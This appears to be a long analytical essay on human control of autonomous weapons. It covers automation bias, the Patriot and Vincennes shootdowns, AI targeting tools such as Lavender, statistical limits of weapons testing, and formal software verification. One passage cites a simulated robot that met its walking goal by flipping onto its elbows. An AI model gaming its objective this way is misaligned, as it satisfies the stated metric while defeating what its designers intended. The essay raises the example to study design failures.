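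Continuing to search is the riskiest response because it leaves the choice of target to the software. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage. Such equipment could let a drone find targets without a link, but its presence does not prove that no operator was connected during the strike.

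The designer must also decide how long the link must be silent before the munition treats it as lost. If the munition in the invented example waits 5 seconds before reacting, it flies another 250 metres. If it reacted at once, it would abandon an attack at every brief dropout.

The ICRC recommends built-in fail-safes for situations when a person cannot intervene safely or at all. For example, a weapon might deactivate itself when it malfunctions or enters an environment it does not recognise. Such a fail-safe can work without a communications link, but only for problems that the software can detect.

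### Approval compared with veto

As in the Reaper example, an attack proceeds under a veto if the operator does not respond, whereas a weapon that needs approval holds fire. In the example with five munitions, the operator has time to review two. The other three strike if the operator has only a veto, but not if each attack needs approval. A jammed link has the same effect as a busy operator, unless the designers have programmed the weapon to treat a lost link differently. A breakdown therefore usually leads to a missed target under approval and to an attack that nobody has checked under a veto.

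Sharkey considers it unacceptable to give an operator only a short time to veto an attack, partly on legal grounds. International humanitarian law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Under a veto, the attack proceeds if an unsure operator does nothing, which reverses that presumption. The argument is weaker for missile defence, because the targets are objects and holding fire can get the crew killed.

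Approval does not protect against a careless yes, and Sharkey also rejects systems in which a person merely approves the computer's choice of target.

Approval and veto also place different demands on the communications link. Scharre imagines a radar-hunting drone that sends its controllers an image of the target and the surrounding area, then waits for permission to fire. This takes relatively little bandwidth, and the link has to work only long enough for one exchange. A veto needs a link that holds until the last moment the weapon can stop. Approval may therefore be more practical where jamming is intermittent, although a drone that never regains contact will not fire.

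An approval can also go out of date. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the officer's approval still allows the swarm to hunt them individually. If a weapon is slow to reach its target, either the approval has to come shortly before the strike or the operator also needs an override.

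The ICRC suggests designing weapons that always alert the operator and leave enough time for a person to intervene or give permission before they attack. The five munitions could circle at 1,500 metres until the operator had reviewed each one, so the last would wait about a minute. That delay might matter little against a parked radar, but a ship's crew with a missile 20 seconds away could not wait that long.

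## How well operators judge what a weapon is doing

An operator with enough time and a working link can still make the wrong decision. One common reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator makes the first kind of error by approving a strike on a civilian weather radar because the screen labels it an enemy radar, and the second by letting a munition dive on that radar because no alarm sounded. Errors of omission matter most for operators who can only veto an attack, because the attack goes ahead if they do nothing.

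People also err in the other direction by rejecting a machine's output in favour of their own judgement even when the machine is more reliable, a tendency called algorithm aversion. To avoid both mistakes, operators have to know when their particular machine is likely to be wrong.

### Why better automation makes supervision harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, is the classic account of the problem. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the process and take over when something fails. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement makes operators less able to take over. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also know less about the current state of the process because they have not been running it. Yet they have to take over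 when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Operators become worse prepared as the system becomes more reliable, because they get less practice and see fewer failures. Suppose a munition's software misidentifies one target in 500, and its operator sees 50 matches a year. The operator will see one error every ten years on average, so an error may well be the first that operator has seen.

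In Inner Airmanship's *Isn't It Ironic, Don't You Think* (2018), a pilot applies Bainbridge's argument to flying. Switching off the autopilot when you choose to, knowing what the aircraft is doing, is very different from taking over because the autopilot has disconnected itself.

Operators can also lose situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. A person can have one part without the others, for example by seeing a radar blip without realising that it is an airliner. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that people who have only been monitoring are slower to notice something abnormal and take longer to regain control. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The next year, a general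 asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot fires interceptors at aircraft and incoming missiles. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

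The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22 and had just begun to descend. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

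The machine wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's crew believed the classification and took the lack of a reply to their identification query as support for it. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without the aircrew knowing, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's crew also had a poor picture of other traffic because much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

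The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. The inquiry said the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. If Hawley is right, the crew had little time to investigate, although even a short delay might have helped. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile.

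After this shootdown, commanders wanted to check again before anything fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the launchers could not fire until someone switched them to ready. On April 2, Hawley writes, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

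The official summary, however, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, says that command centre staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" against what they took for an Iraqi missile. On this account, they meant to shoot, and their mistake was believing the false track. Hawley's account differs in that the tactical director also misunderstood what the order would do.

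The standby arrangement was supposed to work like an approval, but it protected the F/A-18 only as long as everyone remembered what "ready" meant in automatic mode. Even after launch, Patriot operators can abort an interceptor. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

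The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles there, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 percent, were wrongful shootdowns of friendly aircraft, even though such shootdowns occurred only once per 20,500 sorties.

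Both figures describe the same performance, though the first is only a rough guide because many sorties never came near a Patriot unit. A crew that watched thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely had good reason to trust the system in general. But the crew needed to ask how likely a "missile" on the screen was to be a real missile, given that friendly aircraft were so much more common.

There is also some evidence that operators lose skills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". This fits Bainbridge's argument, though the briefing attributed the loss to narrow training, not automation.

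### Iran Air Flight 655 and the Black Hawks

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. All 290 people on board the plane died.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport that Flight 655 had just left. The inquiry suggested that once crew members expected an attack, they unconsciously distorted later information to fit.

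This case is better described as a loss of situational awareness than as algorithm aversion, which is how Kahn and colleagues present it. They say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output, which seems too strong. Aegis showed the crew the right altitude and code, but they still had to work out what these meant, and they got it wrong.

The captain could have saved Flight 655 without an override, because the missiles could not be fired without his order. A second look at the altitude display could have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but he had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, in the middle of a gun battle.

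The fighter pilots who shot down the two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 had even more direct control, because they chose the targets and fired the weapons themselves. They flew past the helicopters to identify them by eye and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. GAO (1997), the investigative office of the US Congress, reviewed the military's investigations of the attack. An autonomous weapon might or might not have made the same mistake, but the case shows that a fair assessment would compare such a weapon with real pilots, who sometimes misidentify what they see.

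Accident inquiries explain how operators' judgement fails but are a poor guide to how often it fails. They leave out most cases in which an operator noticed a false alarm and held fire, because inquiries are rarely held when there has been no accident. In experiments, researchers can count correct judgements as well as errors.

### What experiments have measured

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had about 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They were adult members of the public, not soldiers, and had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by comparing features such as wing and tail shape.

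Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

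People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a beginner's overconfidence. They think people with no background distrust AI, people with a little trust it too much, and people with a lot judge better when to rely on it.

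The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50 percent, and people who can barely do a task may be sensible to take advice. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice less often (18 percent) than those who got none right (more than 25 percent).

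Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of the experiment | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, from AI or a person | 14% | 23% |
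| Followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds (estimate adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and the participant could see enough of the aircraft to check. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the source had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the young civilians.

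Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered, they were all at an American academy, and they did the task three years after the civilians, when chatbots had made AI much more familiar. The statistical adjustment covers age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, but not every other difference between a cadet and a young civilian in Sweden or Japan. Cadets are also students, and most have never operated a weapon system in combat.

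Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably inflated. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, so they received advice in roughly 1,580 easier rounds. The analysis includes 1,592 rounds, so it seems to cover nearly every round with AI advice. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already answered correctly and kept their answer.

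Participants in these experiments always answered before they saw the advice, while a Patriot operator sees a symbol already labeled "missile". Forming your own opinion first probably makes it easier to disagree with a machine. The experiments also tested only errors of commission. Participants never had to notice, without a prompt, that an automatic process had gone wrong, and noticing this is the main job of an operator on the loop.

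### Why more suspicion is not always better

Operators who trust their weapons less can avoid shooting at some friendly aircraft, but they can also miss real threats. Suppose an air defence system raises 1,000 alarms, of which 990 are real missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. An operator who approves every shot will shoot at all 10 aircraft. A more sceptical operator, who recognises 8 of the 10 aircraft but also dismisses 5 percent of the real missiles, will shoot at 2 aircraft but let about 50 missiles through.

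Whether this is an improvement depends on the weapon. Missing 50 targets to avoid 8 wrongful strikes might be acceptable for a munition that hunts radars, but it could be disastrous for a battery defending a city. Operators help most when they can tell doubtful cases from clear ones, which usually takes information that the machine lacks or has misread. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed better information about friendly air traffic more than it needed a general distrust of the system.

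### Quick checks of AI-generated targets

The best-known allegation of careless human approval concerns Lavender, software that recommends targets and that Israeli intelligence allegedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on the system, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. The sources said that for a period early in the war, officers often treated its output almost as an order. One said that they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

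The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements.

Kahn and colleagues also write, in a footnote citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, that the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, part of the problem lies with commanders rather than individual officers, because when commanders accept less certain identifications, more wrong names reach the people who check them, however careful those people are. The public evidence does not establish how long the checks lasted.

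Lavender applied no force, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The allegation is still relevant to direct control because it describes a person formally approving every attack. Twenty seconds may be long enough to recognise a radar in a picture, but not to examine the intelligence linking a particular man to an armed group.

Armies have a strong incentive to use such software with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps find and identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting operation from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. American forces also used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, where it helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time. Speed does not prove that the checks were poor, since software can save time on tasks such as passing on data. But with more targets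 and fewer people, each target gets less human attention unless the software frees people to do more checking.

### Control in name only

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that as militaries added automation to air defence over several decades, operators kept their formal place in the decision but had less and less influence over particular uses of force. They argue that operators need to understand how the system picks targets, where it tends to fail, and what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's output. They conclude that operators often lack this understanding and ability, so their control can be merely nominal.

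The US Army required "positive human control" over the Patriot missile system but never clearly defined it. Drawing on his experience inside the Army, Hawley writes that officials were satisfied with little more than a "warm body" at the controls. In his view, a system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode its manual describes.

Bode and Watts draw heavily on accidents, including Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns, so their work shows that operators can have control in name only and that this has killed people, but not how common it is. Operators may also exercise control in ways that are hard to see in a single engagement, such as switching to semi-automatic mode when many friendly aircraft are in the area. Still, a government that cites an operator as a safeguard should be able to show that the operator can recognise the system's mistakes.

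### What training and design can improve

Defenders of human supervision can reply that these failures had specific causes, many of which armies can fix. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew's training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. Hawley describes training that relied on rote drills, and an Army practice of moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. A better-trained crew might do much better.

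The West Point results are consistent with this, as is other research on how people learn to trust machines. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Instructors could add realistic errors to simulations so that crews do not see their first false track in combat. After the shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to Patriot training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications.

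Hawley (2007) observed a 2006 test of new Patriot software in which crews made many of the same mistakes as in Iraq, and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". But the crews had not met their training objectives before the test began, so the test is better evidence of how hard it is to get an army to train people properly than of what good training can achieve. A decade later, Hawley reported that these mistaken attacks still occurred in tests, especially when operators met situations they had not trained for.

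Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective interface designs encourage people to verify the machine's output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A Patriot display might show the speed and altitude that led to a classification and ask the operator to compare them with the expected routes of friendly aircraft. Such checks take time, so they suit a slow search better than a missile attack.

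Armies can also change each person's workload. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that people rely more on a machine when a task is difficult. This may have been reasonable, because some of those rounds hid a feature that participants needed. The Army tried moving Patriot's firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger coordination centre with a better view of the airspace. A larger team can share the watching and checking, but it takes longer to agree, and information can get lost between its members, as it did aboard the radar aircraft in 1994.

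*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users. This seems right for Patriot, because the training, the display and the commanders all encouraged operators to trust the system quickly, and telling them to be more careful would have done little to counter that.

Hawley favours better training but doubts it can solve the problem of vigilance. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, and he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation in many respects. He also accepts that large missile attacks require a high degree of automation. For a weapon that rarely makes mistakes, it may therefore be better to give operators a few decisions that need active thought, such as when to switch on the automatic mode, than to ask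 them to watch every engagement for an error they may never have seen.

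## What testing and design can show about a weapon's behaviour

Because operators will miss some of a weapon's mistakes, a lot depends on how often it makes them. Engineers, testers and lawyers try to establish this before anyone uses the weapon in war. Their methods are good at finding faults that somebody thought to look for, but much worse at finding those that appear only in conditions nobody anticipated.

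### From requirements to retesting

Engineers start by writing requirements for what the weapon must and must not do. They might require the radar-hunting munition to recognise a certain type of radar from 1,500 metres away and never to attack anything outside its assigned area. They then check that the finished munition meets these requirements (verification) and that the requirements suit the real task (validation).

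A weapon can pass verification and still be wrong for its task. The Patriot system that misclassified a British Tornado in 2003 seems to have applied its overly broad criteria as written, so checking the software against them would not have revealed the fault. The ICRC describes a similar problem in a simulation. Developers gave a six-legged robot the goal of walking with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. It learned to flip over and walk on its elbows, which met the goal perfectly.

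The Department of Defense requires realistic developmental and operational testing. Developmental tests help engineers find faults while they are still building the weapon. In operational tests, ordinary crews use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. A munition that works well for its designers may perform worse when a tired crew loads the wrong target profile.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined this treaty but reviews its weapons under its own rules. According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021), such reviews assess whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it can distinguish combatants from non-combatants, and whether people can control its effects.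 Lawyers can judge the suffering largely from the warhead, but they need test results to judge how well an autonomous weapon makes that distinction. The law sets no maximum error rate, so they must also decide whether the measured rate is low enough for the places where the army plans to use the weapon.

The people who will use the weapon learn the testers' findings in training. If testers flew the munition only in dry weather, its crew and their commander need to know that.

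A software update can make earlier test results obsolete. Engineers therefore run regression tests, which repeat old trials on the new version to check that everything still works. These tests are easy to automate but cover only problems that someone has already thought of. An update that adds a new enemy radar to the target profile might also make the profile match a civilian radar that the munition used to ignore. The old trials will miss this unless they included that civilian radar. Lawyers may also have to review the weapon again, because the version they reviewed attacked a narrower set of objects.

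### Reliable weapons that fail unpredictably

Two types of munition can be equally reliable but differ in how predictable their failures are. For example, each might attack the wrong object 10 times in 1,000 trials, one only in heavy rain and the other at scattered moments with no pattern that anyone can find. A commander can plan around the first type's failures by not launching it in heavy rain, but cannot plan around the second type's.

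The ICRC distinguishes narrow predictability, which is knowing how a weapon works, from broad predictability, which is knowing what will happen when people use it. A landmine that always explodes under a certain weight is simple and reliable, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it or when. A radar-hunting munition has the same limitation. Trials on a test range can establish narrow predictability, but broad predictability also depends on where and for how long people use the weapon.

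A weapon can also work well for years before it fails in a way nobody foresaw. Scharre recounts how eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems at once when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone involved knew the date line existed, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it.

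Complex software makes such surprises hard to rule out. Scharre cites a 2004 programming handbook that gave an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, though rigorous testing had cut the rate to 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower range would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most of these would probably never matter, but testers cannot try every combination of circumstances to find the ones that do.

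Some accidents involve no coding error. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. An emergency valve that should have been open was closed, and the operators took eight minutes to notice because a repair tag for other equipment hid the warning light. Scharre uses the case to explain Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems will eventually fail if trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others. This may well be true of autonomous weapons, but "eventually" could mean next month or in a thousand years, so an army still needs to estimate how often they will fail.

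### What a clean test record allows

If a munition makes no wrong attack in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

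The rule follows from a short calculation. If the weapon fails in a share *p* of attacks, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is 1 failure in 1,000. A weapon that failed at that rate would still pass all 3,000 trials about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 100 times in 100,000 attacks.

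| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong attacks in 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials cannot show that. To make the bound ten times lower, testers need ten times as many trials, which soon becomes expensive. If each trial used up a munition worth $100,000, the 3,000 trials would cost $300 million. One failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and testers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

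The trials also have to be independent. Suppose that testers fly the munition 100 times at each of 30 sites. If something about a site can cause it to make an error, such as a metal roof that reflects radio signals, the second flight there will probably have the same result as the first. In the worst case, the testers have 30 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the bound is 1 in 10.

Testers also have to fly the munition past civilian radars to learn whether it attacks them, because flights against real enemy radars measure only how often it finds its target. Suppose it passes 3,000 civilian radars without attacking any. It could still attack 1 in 1,000 of them, and at that rate, a mission that passes 200 civilian radars has about an 18 percent chance of attacking at least one.

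Strictly speaking, the count starts again after every software update, because the clean trials were run on the old version. Engineers can carry the results over if they can show that the update does not affect how the munition recognises targets. Otherwise, an army that updates its software every month needs 3,000 new trials a month, and it can probably run that many only in a simulator.

### When the trials do not resemble the battlefield

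The rule of three holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Suppose testers never tried the munition under jamming, and the enemy jams 10 percent of attacks. The 3,000 failure-free trials then put an upper limit on the failure rate only for the other 90 percent. If the munition goes wrong in one jammed attack out of five, it will make about 2,000 wrong attacks in 100,000, which is twenty times the limit calculated from the trials.

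New surroundings have the same effect without any enemy action. An army might test its munition in a desert and then use it along a coast, where fishing boats carry navigation radars that the testers never considered. The ICRC points out that a system can be predictable in one environment and unpredictable in another.

Simulators let testers add jamming, coasts and fishing boats cheaply. But the ICRC notes that developers must know all the critical scenarios, and how to recreate them faithfully, to build an accurate one. If they leave out reflections from metal roofs, no number of simulated flights will show how the weapon responds to them. Testers can compare the simulator with live flights, but the shortage of live flights that made them want a simulator also limits this comparison.

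Deception is harder to allow for because an enemy chooses conditions deliberately. By putting small stickers on a stop sign, researchers have made the image recognition used in self-driving cars classify it as a speed limit sign. Few people attempt this on ordinary streets, but the ICRC says an army should assume that its opponent is constantly trying to trick its weapons. A pattern that fools the munition but would occur in only one in a million random encounters might appear in most of its attacks a week after the enemy discovers it.

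Devitt describes a kind of deception that a test could easily miss. A soldier in a tank is about to fire at a building when a usually reliable data feed warns of civilians in front of it. An enemy has taken over the feed and invented the civilians, but real civilians happen to be walking past, so the warning is correct. Testers who scored only the outcome would record a success. To find the fault, they would have to change the facts, for instance by clearing the street, and see whether the warning disappears. Devitt takes this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth.

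An enemy can also cut off some of the information that a weapon's good record depended on. Devitt describes a drone that identifies targets using its own image recognition, an operator's judgement and outside intelligence. If the enemy cuts the links, the drone has only its image recognition, and Devitt suggests that it may then have to withdraw. A failure rate measured with all three sources does not show how the drone performs with one, so testers need to try it with each link cut.

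If a weapon continues to learn after release, as some machine-learning systems do, its test results apply to an earlier version, and an enemy may be able to influence what it learns next. The ICRC noted in 2019 that most civilian developers stopped training before release because systems that learned during use made more errors. An army can also stop training before release and change the weapon only through updates it has tested.

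### Current target recognition

Early studies of image recognition found odd failures. In one that Scharre described, a neural network, a type of machine-learning software, identified patterns resembling static as animals with more than 99.6 percent confidence. The ICRC concluded in 2019 that machines do not see as people do and make mistakes that no person would. Image recognition has since improved so much that these findings do not indicate how often a current drone makes mistakes.

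The best public evidence about current systems is that CSIS found them in routine use in Ukraine, which suggests that they work well enough to be worth paying for. Routine use is weak evidence of how often they attack the wrong target. A crew soon notices if its drones keep missing tanks, but it may never learn what a drone hit after losing contact. Armies also have good reason to keep error rates secret, since an enemy could use them to design better decoys.

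A useful test report would give the share of civilian objects that the software mistakes for targets, separately for conditions such as smoke, darkness and camouflage. A single accuracy score hides these errors. If 95 percent of the vehicles in a test are tanks, software that calls every vehicle a tank will score 95 percent, even though it is wrong about all the others.

Better recognition also solves only part of the problem, because a camera often cannot show a target's legal status, as with the bus that had stopped carrying troops. More capable AI could use more context, such as where the bus has come from. Devitt thinks that machines may eventually reason about many aspects of distinction and proportionality faster and more comprehensively than people do. That would make them more useful but harder to test, because testers can easily agree on whether a picture shows a tank but would have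 much more trouble agreeing on the right answer in thousands of cases that require weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage.

### One error in many weapons

The harm a flaw does depends on how many weapons share it, as well as on the failure rate. Scharre points out that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every other weapon of the same type. They can all make the same mistake under the conditions that cause it, and can keep making it until someone intervenes or they run out of ammunition. He argues that people err in more varied ways, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake.

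Suppose that 100 crews each have a 1 percent chance of making a wrong attack on any given day, independently of one another. They make one wrong attack a day on average, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten million. Suppose instead that 100 identical drones share a flaw, and that on 1 percent of days something triggers it in all of them, causing each to make one wrong attack. The average is still one wrong attack a day, but whenever the flaw is triggered, 100 wrong attacks happen on the same day.

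As with a single drone, the total also depends on how fast people react:

**wrong attacks = weapons in use × attacks per hour by each × share that go wrong × hours until someone stops them**

If 200 drones each attack once an hour and a flaw makes one attack in five go wrong, they make 120 wrong attacks in the three hours headquarters might take to notice and ground them. If headquarters grounds them in 15 minutes, they make 10. Reacting that quickly would be difficult, because the first few wrong attacks may look like unrelated accidents, and drones without a link cannot report what they have hit.

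Scharre's contrast between people and machines is a matter of degree. Soldiers with the same training and displays also tend to make the same mistakes, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Identical software is also easier to correct, since engineers can fix a flaw in every weapon with one update, while retraining thousands of soldiers takes months. An army can also give a new version to a few units first, so that they find its flaws before everyone has it. This works better against accidents than against an enemy who has discovered a weakness and waits to exploit it in a large attack.

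### The Pentagon's testing office

The American armed services test their own weapons, and a separate Pentagon office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the tests. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law.

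GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that these changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. A critical letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office (2026), which cites GAO's audit, says authorised civilian posts were cut from 126 to 30. GAO's figures show that the number had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list fell from 265 weapon programs in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in fields they did not know well, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

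In his memorandum, Hegseth promised savings of more than $300 million a year, and GAO agrees that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. GAO's findings concern the strength of checks on all kinds of weapons, so they do not show that autonomous weapons have become less reliable. But an army that relies on testing instead of an operator needs someone independent to report when the tests were too easy.

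The gap may be widest for new technology. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and weapons it wants to field quickly. According to the letter, the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. Drones whose software changes every few weeks are natural candidates for this route.

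Outsiders can also now see less of the test results. According to Warren's office, all the testing office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website by the end of July 2026. The letter also says the Pentagon had not acted on any of 13 recommendations GAO made in December 2025 for improving its testing policies, which often failed to involve testers early in a program.

### What formal proof can establish

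Tests check only some of the cases a program could face, but a formal proof can cover all of them. Engineers describe the program and the machine it runs on mathematically and state exactly what the program must or must not do. They then prove step by step from this description that the program meets the requirement, and a small, trusted piece of software checks each step.

Such proofs used to take experts years, so engineers seldom attempted them for ordinary software. AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

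In a fuzz test, developers run a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs within a few weeks. Each proof shows that a program will finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

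The proofs hold for a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux with a fixed amount of memory, and for programs that do one thing at a time. They do not rule out other kinds of bugs in the same libraries. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a similar proof for a program on x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more common. Both projects worked on the compiled program, the version that the machine runs, so a fault in the software that translates the programmers' code cannot undermine the result.

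A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. It can crash the program, and an enemy can sometimes exploit it to take control. A proof that no such error is possible in a weapon's software could close off one way of hijacking the weapon. Testers can never establish this by trying attacks one after another.

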